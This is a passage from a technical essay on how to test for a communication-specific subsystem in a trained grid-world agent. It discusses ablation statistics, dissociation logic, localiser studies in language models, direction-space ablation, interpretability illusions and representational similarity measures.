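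Both ablations halve the agent's success at informing by symbol, so only the other tasks can distinguish their effects. The first four tasks form a two-by-two design that varies purpose (informing or not) and output (symbols or moves). Ablating the first set lowers success by an average of 41.5 points on the two informing tasks and 2 points on the lock and navigation tasks. Grouped by output, the same losses average 23.5 points for symbols and 20 for moves. The loss therefore differs by 39.5 points between purposes and 3.5 between outputs. For the second set, it differs by 1 point between purposes and 42 between outputs.

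The first set looks specific to communication, while the second seems to handle symbol output. The interception task supports the first interpretation, because losing the partner model should have ruined performance on that task too.

Comparing raw point losses can be misleading when tasks have different floors. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the intact agent has 65 points to lose on informing by symbol and 55 on informing by movement. Ablating the first set removes 45 of the 65 points and 38 of the 55, or 69 per cent in both cases, so the damage to the two informing tasks is even more alike than it appears from the raw scores.

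All this depends on showing that the ablation spared the other three tasks, and a statistically nonsignificant drop in performance doesn't show that. Suppose the agent opens 90 of 100 locks before the ablation and 83 of 100 after it. The difference isn't significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 16, so 100 episodes per condition are too few to rule out serious harm to the lock task.

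The experimenter should instead fix an equivalence bound in advance, the largest change that would still count as negligible. If the bound is 5 points, a task counts as spared only when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies between a loss of 5 and a gain of 5. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one against each end of the range. With 2,000 episodes before ablation and 2,000 after, a fall in success on the lock task from 90 to 88 per cent gives an interval for the loss of 0.4 to 3.6 points. This loss is statistically significant, but the task still counts as spared because the whole interval lies within the bound.

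These intervals apply to only one trained agent. Another agent with the same design might distribute computation across its units differently, so the experimenter should train several agents and repeat the whole procedure on each.

### When one task needs more of a shared resource

The first set's scores show a single dissociation, in which one ablation impairs some tasks and spares others. This pattern can arise even if nothing in the agent is specific to communication. Suppose all five tasks rely on the ability to hold information from one step to the next, and the intact agent has 100 points of this ability. The two informing tasks need 70 points each, and the lock, navigation and interception tasks need 40 each. An ablation that leaves the agent with 60 points will impair both informing tasks and spare the other three.

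Matching the tasks' success rates before ablation doesn't prevent this, because an agent with 100 points can succeed nine times in ten both at a task that needs 40 points and at one that needs 70.

One check is to make the lock harder, for instance by having the agent remember three lit corners in order. The lock is hard enough when ablating random sets of units hurts performance on it as readily as it hurts informing. If ablating the candidate units still ruins informing but spares this harder lock, a shared resource becomes a poor explanation.

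Another answer is a double dissociation, in which the experimenter also finds a different set of units whose removal impairs the lock and navigation but spares both informing tasks. Cutting the common supply could not do this, since any cut that leaves less than 40 points also leaves less than 70. Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, similarly rank a single dissociation in brain scans as the weakest evidence of separate processes, and a double dissociation in which the two effects cross over as the strongest.

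### Double dissociation without modules

Even so, a double dissociation doesn't show what the two damaged parts do. Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) is the classic demonstration, and *Commentary on Thomas* describes how it works. Plaut trained a network to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back, and depended less on its feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly hurt abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly hurt concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections to different degrees, although this pattern of damage would usually be taken as evidence of a separate module for each kind.

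The same thing could happen in the grid world. If informing depended more on memory and the lock depended more on what the agent can currently see, then damage to memory would mainly hurt informing and damage to vision would mainly hurt the lock. The two damaged parts would be distinct, but neither would be specific to communication. Making the lock require memory too, as in the version where the agent must recall whether the door is already open, helps guard against this, because damage to memory should then hurt both.

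Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and explains them as the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that random lesions to the grid-world agent lower its informing and lock scores equally on average, but that the difference between the two losses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will lower the informing score by at least 20 points more than the lock score, and about 23 will do the reverse. An experimenter who published one of each would seem to have found two subsystems. This is a good reason to choose the candidates before looking at any scores, and to publish the whole distribution for the random sets.

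Chatham and Badre raise a subtler problem, using an imaging study of planning in which one brain region responded more to one kind of difficulty and a second region responded more to another. Both kinds of difficulty might simply increase the number of moves a person has to look ahead, one by a little and the other by a lot. If one region is most active when people look a few moves ahead and the other when they look many moves ahead, a single process produces a perfect double dissociation. The argument about 40 and 70 points doesn't cover this case, because activity in each region rises and then falls as the demand grows.

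Some of the agent's units might hold small amounts of information and others large amounts. If the lock needed little memory and informing needed a lot, ablating each group in turn would produce the double dissociation even if no part of the agent were specific to communication.

Chatham and Badre recommend varying the two supposed processes independently, which turns the two-by-two comparison into a two-by-two-by-two one. For the agent, this could mean testing both informing and the lock with a light and a heavy memory load. Suppose one ablation hurts informing at both loads and spares the lock at both, and another ablation does the reverse. If the heavy lock needs more memory than light informing, the order of the four conditions from least to most memory is light lock, light informing, heavy lock, heavy informing. For memory load alone to explain the results, the units that matter for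 informing would have to become important, then unimportant, then important again as the load rises. Chatham and Badre consider such a double reversal too unlikely to take seriously. Their argument works only if the loads overlap in this way, because if even light informing needs more memory than the heavy lock, a single process can still explain all the results.

Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for inferring the structure of a mind, and that each case must be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. That seems right for trained agents too. A double dissociation is strong evidence against a single shared resource, but researchers can only tell whether the damaged part serves communication, memory or something else by choosing tasks that separate these functions.

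### Localisers in language models

Experimenters have used localisers and ablation most widely on language models, to test whether a model has separate parts for language, arithmetic or social reasoning. The results therefore provide evidence about the method but little about communication.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a contrast from brain imaging. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, then selected the units that responded most reliably to the sentences and set them to zero. In a model with 131,072 units, the top 1 per cent is about 1,310. Mistral-7B originally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after losing the same number of random units. Without its language units, it repeated the word "fool". Across ten models, zeroing language units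 that made up just 0.125 per cent of the total clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while zeroing random units made little difference.

Hanna and colleagues object that the result may have nothing to do with language. Language models contain a few outlier neurons with activity up to 20 times that of others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to select these neurons. Storing their values less precisely can severely impair a model, and zeroing them would do more damage.

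AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t, which weakens part of this objection. Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 leaves t unchanged because its variability grows by the same factor, so an outlier would get onto the list only if it also reliably distinguished sentences from non-words. But an outlier that did so could cause most of the damage, and the random sets do little to rule this out. If a model has ten outliers, a random 1 per cent of its units will include none of them about nine times in ten. A comparison set with matched activity would control for this.

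Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, took more precautions. For each of 67 points of English grammar, they looked for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, choosing the units with 500 sentence pairs and measuring accuracy on another 500. To check whether outliers dominated the method, they also labelled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" at random and repeated the search on two halves of the data. If outliers did dominate, the two halves should have produced much the same units. The halves shared about 1 per cent of their units, compared with 63 to 95 per cent with the real labels.

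Zeroing the top 1 per cent of units for a point of grammar lowered accuracy on it by an average of 7.61 per cent, compared with 1.68 per cent for random units. Replacing the top units' activations with their averages also did more harm than ablating random units, so the effect doesn't depend on zeroing. The drop ranged from 0.76 per cent to 20.91 per cent across the seven models, so testing only one model could have shown almost no effect.

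In the same study, different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and a plural noun, shared 15 to 23 per cent of their top units with one another, but only 6 to 8 per cent with other points of grammar. A communication-specific subsystem in the agent would similarly require a large overlap between the units that matter for informing by symbol and those that matter for informing by movement.

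Localisers for social reasoning have done much worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialised for it in only four of their ten models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested the method on 16 models. It located social units by contrasting ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs, and mathematical units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. Zeroing the top 1 per cent of units did not lower scores significantly more than zeroing random units. On one set of mathematical problems, zeroing the least active units lowered scores the most. On all three social tests, zeroing the mathematical units lowered scores more than zeroing the social ones.

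The comparison with random units does not show whether the social units had no special effect or 11 models were too few to detect one. An equivalence bound solves this problem. The comparison between the two localisers is stronger evidence against a special role for the social units, because ablating them impaired performance on the social tests less than ablating the "mathematical" units did. This may be partly because hard sums differ from easy ones mainly in difficulty, so the "mathematical" units could be ones used in any demanding problem. For the same reason, an informing task that is harder than its control would pick out the wrong units in the agent.

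*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* got much clearer results by ranking neurons by their influence on the answer. It covers 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The experimenters selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, then gave the model a problem from a different task. As it worked, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on a version of the same problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 per cent when they didn't. The same-domain drop was smallest for social reasoning, where overwriting the neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 per cent on social tasks and 2.0 per cent on tasks in other domains.

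Zeroing the neurons gave similar results, so the gentler ablation probably doesn't explain why this study succeeded where Jamaa and colleagues failed. The more likely reason is how the experimenters chose the neurons, though the models and tasks differed too. This is a reason to rank the grid-world agent's units by influence as well as by activity. The study is also the best precedent for the agent's five tasks, because the experimenters scored every ablation on every other task.

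### Lesions found by searching for a pattern

The experimenter could try thousands of ablations and keep the one whose scores best match 45, 42, 88, 93 and 83, instead of choosing units by their activity. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 of 100 hidden units, so a good search may well find a match, but it is less clear what that match would mean.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) ran a search of this kind to make language models write like people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and ungrammatical, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but makes little sense. The experimenters trained a classifier to recognise both types, using transcripts of patients telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then disabled the model's attention heads, the components that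 carry information between words, one at a time, and ranked them by how much the model's answer resembled the target type of aphasia. Next, they disabled the heads together in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 0.5. Finally, they restored any heads that did not need to be disabled.

The search reached its target in 38 of 42 combinations of model, story and type of aphasia. The best method based on transcript statistics reached it in 10. On its own, this result looks like strong evidence that the models have separate components for grammar and for meaning.

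But the pattern rarely appeared outside the answer used in the search. When the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions responded to other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The lesions still reduced the median score on 15 short language questions from 8.5 to 4. The models had lost language ability in general, and the search had found the combination of heads that made this loss look like a particular disorder in one story.

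Two further results support the same conclusion. For the same model and story, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion. And when restoring one head made the aphasia disappear, 80 per cent of the answers became garbled and only 13 per cent became normal. If each head in the lesion had supported grammar, restoring one should have repaired the grammar a little. The overlap alone doesn't rule out separate functions, because different directions within the same heads could serve each function, and ablating whole heads can't distinguish them.

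The timing of the ablation also mattered. Keeping all the heads active while the model read the prompt, and disabling the lesioned ones only while it wrote, undid the effects of 53 of the 54 lesions found across a larger group of models. The grid-world agent's hidden layer also carries information forward, so its experimenter should compare disabling the candidates throughout an episode with disabling them only when the agent emits a symbol.

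A search is still a reasonable way to find candidates, provided that the final test uses new goals, new maps and new partners. It also needs its own control, in which the experimenter uses the same method to search for a pattern that none of the four accounts predicts, such as losing the lock and informing by movement while keeping everything else. If that pattern is just as easy to find, then finding the communicative pattern is mainly evidence that the search is flexible.

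### When other components compensate

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it was. Experimenters have often found that when they remove an important component from a language model, other components seem to take over part of its function, so the behaviour partly survives.

Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict, and many later neurons pushed against the verdict even when the model was intact. When the experimenters weakened the main signal, this opposition weakened too, so the model lost less than it otherwise would have. This is a simpler explanation for the compensation than a backup that switches on when the main component fails.

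The evidence comes from changing the main signal by degrees. For a later neuron r, the contribution to the correct verdict at dose λ was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A counterweight has a negative slope γ. For example, a hypothetical neuron with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, where λ is 1, and so opposes the right answer. When an ablation reduces λ to 0, the neuron contributes +1. This increase of 3 offsets part of the loss, so if the main neuron's own contribution fell by 10, the model would lose only 7.

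A backup that switched on at a threshold would have produced a flat line followed by a jump. Of the 81 later components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. The experiment covers only one kind of question and one position in the answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

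Compensation makes a communication-specific subsystem easier to miss in the grid-world agent. Removing the subsystem might lower informing by symbol only from 90 to 75 per cent, because units that normally suppress the choice of symbol would do so less. Testing several doses between +1 and −1 could show whether other units' contributions shift in proportion. The agent also has to stop learning before the test, or it may relearn the task with the remaining units.

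Compensation affects the spared tasks as well. A lock score of 88 per cent shows that the agent can open the lock without the candidate units, but the intact agent may still use them for this task, since other components could be compensating for their absence. The units would still qualify as communication-specific, because the definition depends only on what the agent needs. To claim that they play no part in opening locks, an experimenter would have to measure their contribution in the intact agent.

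## Ablating directions in activation space

Two functions can be completely separate even when every unit serves both. So the agent may use different machinery for informing and for the control tasks, even if every set of units that the experimenter ablates harms them alike.

Two hidden units are enough to show this. Let *a* be +1 if the partner should go north and −1 if it should go south. Let *b* be +1 if the agent itself should step left and −1 if it should step right. Suppose the units' activities are

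h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b

The rest of the network recovers *a* as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and *b* as (h₁ − h₂)/2. If the experimenter sets h₁ to zero, the estimate of *a* becomes (a − b)/2, which has the right sign when *a* and *b* differ but is zero when they are equal. They are equal in half of all episodes, and the agent guesses in those, so it sends its partner the right way 75 per cent of the time. Its own steps are also right 75 per cent of the time, and ablating h₂ instead gives the same two scores.

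Now suppose the experimenter keeps both units but subtracts their average, *a*, from each, leaving activities of *b* and −*b*. The agent still always steps the right way, but it can only guess where to send its partner. Setting both units to their average has the opposite effect. The agent therefore uses one direction in activation space (both units rising together) to direct its partner and another (one rising as the other falls) to choose its own steps. This is a perfect double dissociation that ablating single units could not reveal.

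### Searching for separable directions

Saha and colleagues devised a way to find such directions in networks with hundreds of units. They write the units' activities as a list of numbers, h, and multiply it by a square matrix Q:

z = Qh

Each number in z is a weighted sum of the units' activities. They divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual for everything else. Each block corresponds to a subspace, a set of directions that may each combine many units. To test block A, they set its numbers to zero, multiply z by the inverse of Q to convert it back to unit activities, and continue running the network. They do this at every time step and score the network on both tasks, then repeat the test with block B.

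For recurrent networks, they fit Q jointly with two linear readouts. One readout has to produce the correct answers to task A from block A alone, and the other has to produce the correct answers to task B from block B alone. The final scores come from 500 new trials of each task.

The freedom that Q has to transform the activity defines three levels of modularity:

- In unit-level modularity, Q is a permutation, which only reorders the units, so each block consists of whole units.
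- In orthogonal modularity, Q can also rotate the activity, which preserves all lengths and angles. The two-unit example needs a rotation of 45 degrees.
- In linear modularity, Q can be any invertible matrix, so it can stretch and skew the activity too.

Stretching and skewing help when the directions for two functions are not at right angles. Suppose h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a + 2b. Changes in *a* move the activity along (1, 1), and changes in *b* move it along (1, 2), about 18 degrees away. No rotation can give each its own axis, but a linear map can separate them exactly, because 2h₁ − h₂ = a and h₂ − h₁ = b. This map stretches activity about seven times as much in its most-stretched direction as in its least-stretched one. Saha and colleagues limit this ratio, called the condition number, because a map with a very large condition number can magnify trivial differences.

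They summarise the four losses in a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max[min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0]

S₁ is the drop in task 1's accuracy after zeroing its own block, and C₁ is the drop after zeroing task 2's block. S₂ and C₂ are defined the same way for task 2. The index is the smaller intended loss (S) minus the larger unintended loss (C), or zero if the difference is negative.

Ten of their networks, for example, each saw noisy motion and colour together and had to report one or the other, depending on a cue. Average accuracy was 87.2 per cent on both tasks. Zeroing the motion block lowered it to 50.8 per cent on motion and 83.6 per cent on colour. Zeroing the colour block lowered it to 55.8 per cent on colour and 84.6 per cent on motion. Subtracting the larger unintended loss (0.036) from the smaller intended loss (0.314) gives an index of 0.28 for these averages. Guessing scores 50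 per cent, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37 here.

An ablation can have a positive index and still impair the control tasks. An intended loss of 0.8 with an unintended loss of 0.4 gives the same index as an intended loss of 0.4 with no unintended loss. The experimenter should therefore report the intended and unintended losses separately and require the losses on the control tasks to fall within an equivalence bound, as when ablating units.

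### What unit ablation can miss

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 recurrent units on eleven short cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation. In "Anti", the network must point in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in "DM1" it must report the stronger of two stimuli.

Some of these networks used the softplus activation function, which keeps a unit's activity above zero, and others used tanh, which keeps it between −1 and +1. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks like the tanh ones lack modular structure.

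Ablating units seemed to confirm this. When Saha and colleagues chose the tanh units by how selectively they varied, the index was 0.00, because the damage to the other task outweighed the intended damage. Searching for the best permutation raised it only to 0.08, but a rotation raised it to 0.37 and a general linear map to 0.47. The softplus networks scored between 0.59 and 0.73 at every level, so their separation was visible in individual units. The practical maximum is about 0.8, because a randomly chosen direction would count as correct one time in five. The separation in the tanh networks is therefore substantial but incomplete.

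A negative result from unit ablation therefore counts against a subsystem made of whole units, but the agent may still have one made of directions. Similarly, Jamaa and colleagues did not find "social" units in language models that mattered more than random ones, but those models may still have a social subsystem made of directions. A negative result with rotations doesn't rule out such a subsystem either. In the motion-and-colour networks, permutations and rotations both scored close to zero at every block size, while linear maps with blocks of 15 dimensions averaged 0.277.

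Like a unit, a direction can carry relevant information without being needed for the task. In the same networks, Saha and colleagues identified the single directions along which activity best predicted motion and colour. Each explained about three quarters of the variation in the feature it predicted, but removing any one direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent.

Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models. In GPT-2 XL, they checked whether each block placed a sentence closest to others with the same grammar or the same meaning. Their selectivity score is 0 if both blocks do equally well and 1 if only the block for the tested property succeeds. Permutations scored 0 for both properties, while linear maps scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning. This result shows how information is organised in the model, but they did not zero the blocks to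 test whether the model's abilities depend on them.

### Could the map create the separation?

A general matrix for 256 units has 65,536 adjustable entries, which might be enough to produce a double dissociation in any network. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test this.

The most convincing check used two other pairs of tasks in the same networks: DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli, and DM1 and a version in which the network has to ignore a second set of stimuli. Both tasks in each pair require comparing two stimuli, so a trustworthy method should have difficulty separating them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.

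These pairs also suggest that the blocks for Anti and DM1 held more than just a label for the task. The network received a task label as an input. The tasks in these pairs had different labels too, but the method couldn't separate them.

In the ten motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues compared each fitted map with 100 random maps that stretched activity by the same amounts but in random directions. The fitted maps scored 0.261 on average, the random maps 0.0009, and maps refitted after shuffling the correct answers 0.010. The researchers did not run either control on the tanh networks that scored 0.47. Random maps also test only the flexibility of Q, not the effect of searching for a good Q. The search favoured dissociation, because the researchers saved Q at intervals during fitting and kept the version with the largest intended losses. However, the pairs with shared work went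 through the same search and still failed.

Vision models gave similar results. A linear map separated an image's content from its artistic style, but not when Saha and colleagues assigned the content and style labels at random. It also failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from which digit it showed, as it should, because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the digit.

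Together, these controls make it unlikely that the separation is just an artefact of Q. But the separation can be partial. When Saha and colleagues zeroed the residual in the motion-and-colour networks, accuracy on both tasks fell from 87 to about 72 per cent. The two functions had separable parts but also relied on something in common, and the same could be true of communicating and acting.

### Effects through a normally inactive route

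Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raise a different worry, that changing a direction can alter a network's behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. For an input of x, the units' activities are x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second activity plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always inactive, so the third seems to produce the whole output.

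Suppose the input is 1. The experimenter takes the direction in which the first two units rise together and sets the activity along it to its value for an input of 5. This changes the three activities from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The change came from the disconnected first unit and reached the output through the normally inactive second one, but the result makes the direction appear to carry the input.

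Removing the direction is just as misleading, because it makes the direction seem necessary when it isn't. With an input of 5, the removal changes the activities from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0. But if the experimenter sets the first two units to zero, which also removes the direction, the output stays at 5. This suggests a check for any ablation of directions. If removing a direction destroys a behaviour but removing a larger subspace that contains it does not, the network doesn't need that direction for the behaviour.

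Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody, the model predicts Mary as the recipient. They searched one of its feed-forward layers for a direction that would make the model predict John instead. The layer has 3,072 hidden units, and at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on its output. Intervening along the direction they found removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name, although overwriting the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. After they took out the part of the direction that did not affect the layer's output, its effect fell to 13.5 per cent.

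A direction in the model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, lost much less of its effect under the same treatment. The effect fell from 140.7 per cent to 127.5 per cent, where anything over 100 means that the preference reversed on average. So Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method altogether.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too. In the three-unit network, raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the third unit's direction is partly disconnected. When they remove that part and repeat the change from 1 to 5, the output reaches only 1.8. The test therefore makes the third unit look like an illusion, even though it alone produces the output.

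Their figure depends on using the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, makes the output 5 again. But rescaling the misleading direction also gives 5, so the test can't be used to distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

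Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about GPT-2. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, and that three with effects of this size would change it reliably. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got 4 per cent in the feed-forward layer and 70 per cent in the residual stream, so the two groups agree that the information is mainly in the residual stream.

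The dispute is partly about what to call the effect. A test for a communication-specific subsystem needs to show whether the intact agent needs the directions, and the check with a larger subspace tests this directly. The risk of a misleading result is greatest where many units feed a few outputs, because most directions there don't affect the outputs, and smaller where the ablated activity also feeds back into the whole hidden layer.

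### The chaser and the explorer

Zhang and colleagues ablated directions in agents that interact. A chaser and an explorer moved around a ten-by-ten grid and could see each other only within a seven-by-seven field of vision. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units that chose which of four directions to move in. Both earned rewards for exploring new tiles, and the chaser also earned rewards for colliding with the explorer. The researchers trained ten pairs this way, and other pairs without collision rewards or the sight of a partner.

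Zhang and colleagues then looked for directions that the two networks shared. Partial least squares correlation finds a direction in each network such that activity along the two varies together as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs at right angles to the earlier ones. The agents trained to interact had many more significantly shared directions than the non-social agents. The non-social agents still had almost none when they were given a view of their partner, so seeing the same things was not enough to produce them.

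To test whether the shared directions mattered, they removed the top ten from the chaser's activity before the network computed its action. If P is a matrix whose columns are these ten directions and I is the identity matrix, they replaced the activity h with

(I − PPᵀ)h

The altered chasers ran for 100 episodes of 100 steps. They collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away from it on average. All three changes were statistically significant.

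As a control, they instead removed 25 random directions that did not overlap with the ten shared ones and accounted for about as much of the variation in the chaser's activity. Removing them caused no significant decline in social behaviour, so the loss of that much activity can't explain the original result.

Removing the random directions may still have been inherently less disruptive. The action output has only four units, so at least 252 of the 256 dimensions have no direct effect on it. Two ablations that remove equal amounts of activity can therefore change the chaser's actions by very different amounts. A closer control would use random directions whose removal changes the action probabilities as much as removing the tested directions does.

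A more important gap is that the outcomes the methods list for the ablation (collisions, time in view and distance) are all social. A chaser that had become worse at steering in general would also collide less, see its partner less and stay further away. The number of new tiles it explored would be a natural control, since exploring them also earned rewards. Without that control, the experiment shows that the shared directions matter for chasing but not that they are specific to social behaviour.

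It shows even less about communication, because the agents had no message channel and the chaser's moves were not communicative acts. The chaser gained nothing from the explorer learning where the chaser was going. The strongest shared direction also carried more information about the partner's behaviour than the network's activity as a whole, which favours the explanation that the agent lost its partner model. The equivalent in the grid world would be to test the agent on interception alone. An agent that also sent messages might use the same directions to choose them, or different ones.

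### Applying the method to the five tasks

The simplest way to use Saha and colleagues' method on the grid-world agent would be to treat informing by symbol and opening the coded lock as tasks A and B. This would probably fail even if the agent had a communication-specific subsystem, because each block would have to contain everything its task needs, including the goal's corner and the matching symbol, which both tasks use. The tasks would resemble DM1 and its delayed version, which the method couldn't separate. Because the experimenter carefully matched the lock to the informing task, a difference would be harder to find.

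Saha and colleagues' approach to images is more suitable. They took pairs of images with the same content in different styles and fitted Q so that the content block was similar for both images in a pair. They fitted the style block using pairs with the same style and different content. For the agent, the experimenter can replace content and style with purpose and output. Informing by symbol and informing by movement should have similar purpose blocks, as should the lock and navigation. Informing by symbol and the lock should have similar output blocks, as should informing by movement and navigation. If the goal's corner varies at random within the pairs, it should end up in the residual rather than in either block.

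With 100 hidden units, the experimenter might start with ten dimensions for each block and 80 for the residual, then try other sizes. After fitting Q at each of the three levels, the experimenter tests each block separately by zeroing it at every step of new episodes and scoring all five tasks. Suppose the linear map gives these success rates, in per cent.

| Task | Intact agent | Purpose block zeroed | Output block zeroed |
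|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the partner by symbol | 90 | 41 | 44 |
| Inform the partner by movement | 80 | 38 | 77 |
| Open a coded lock | 90 | 86 | 46 |
| Navigate alone | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| Intercept the partner | 85 | 82 | 83 |

Informing by symbol depends on both blocks, so the double-dissociation index should exclude it. Informing by movement and opening the lock each depend on only one. Zeroing the purpose block lowers informing by movement by 42 points and opening the lock by 4, while zeroing the output block lowers them by 3 and 44. The index is therefore 0.42 − 0.04, or 0.38. The small loss on interception is again evidence against a partner model.

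If permutations of the same agent's units gave an index near zero, the agent would have a communication-specific subspace but no communication-specific units. An index near zero at all three levels, in several agents and with various block sizes, would be real evidence for shared machinery, although the tests would still miss functions that only a nonlinear map can separate.

The agent's mistakes after ablation also help show what the purpose block contains. Because the pairs leave out the goal's corner, the block may contain little more than a signal that somebody needs to be told. If so, ablating it should make the agent stop informing its partner, or behave as it does when alone. If the agent keeps sending symbols but names the wrong corners, the block also contains part of the message's content.

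Like the search for lesions, the search for Q needs a control grouping that none of the accounts predicts. The experimenter can group informing by symbol with navigation, and informing by movement with the lock. If Q can produce a block that serves this grouping equally well, the result for purpose is weak evidence. Removing larger subspaces that contain the purpose block would then help show whether the block's effect comes from a normally inactive route.

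The same agent could also help settle what the chaser experiment left open. The experimenter would record the agent and its partner together, find the ten directions they share most strongly, and remove these from the agent while it performs all five tasks. If the shared directions hold a partner model, informing and interception should both get worse. If interception gets worse but informing, the lock and navigation do not, the agent can choose its messages without the directions it uses to intercept its partner.

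## Comparing the representations behind messages and actions

Experimenters need a candidate subsystem before they can ablate it, and comparing representations is one way to find one. They record the activity that leads to messages and the activity that leads to moves, then check whether the same situations are close together, and the same ones far apart, in both. This doesn't damage the agent, so it is easy to try at every layer.

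Suppose a designer rebuilds the grid-world agent so that a few shared layers process its observations and then split into two branches. One branch, the message pathway, leads to the four symbols, and the other, the action pathway, leads to the four moves. The experimenter presents the agent with a set of situations, records every layer of both branches, and compares each layer of one branch with each layer of the other. In the original agent, the two pathways share every hidden unit, so the experimenter can instead compare the activity of those units in two tasks, such as informing by symbol and navigating alone, with the goal in the same corner.

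### Representational similarity analysis

Unit 12 of the message pathway has no natural counterpart in the action pathway, so comparing the branches unit by unit makes little sense. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead. The experimenter takes each pair of situations and measures how far apart they are in the message pathway, for instance by summing the squared differences in the units' activity. With n situations this gives n(n − 1)/2 distances, d. The action pathway gives a second list, e, for the same pairs. The RSA score is the correlation between the lists:

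r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² Σ(eᵢ − ē)²]

In an example with four situations, the goal is north or south and the agent stands in the west or the east. The message pathway encodes only the goal, while the action pathway encodes the goal and the agent's position, since the right move depends on both.

| Pair of situations | Message distance | Action distance |
|---|---|---|
| North-west, north-east | 0 | 1 |
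| North-west, south-west | 1 | 1 |
| North-west, south-east | 1 | 2 |
| North-east, south-west | 1 | 2 |
| North-east, south-east | 1 | 1 |
| South-west, south-east | 0 | 1 |

North-west here means that the goal is north and the agent is in the west. The correlation between message distances and action distances is 0.5, and it comes entirely from the goal. Each action distance is the message distance plus a position distance. The position distances are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, and they correlate at −0.5 with the message distances because two situations with the same goal always differ in position. Coding the position therefore lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

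Four situations are far too few for a real test, because randomly shuffling the situations in one pathway would still give a score of 0.5 two times out of three. A hundred situations would give 4,950 distances and a much more informative correlation.

RSA results don't depend on which units carry the information, since rotating the activity leaves every distance unchanged. They also don't depend on overall scale. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances, which also discards how much larger one distance is than another.

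### Linear centred kernel alignment

The most common alternative is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommended for neural networks. The experimenter puts the message pathway's activity in a matrix X, with a row for each situation and a column for each unit, and the action pathway's activity in a matrix Y. After subtracting each column's average,

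CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when units in one pathway rise and fall with units in the other. The denominator sets the score to 1 when the pathways match exactly.

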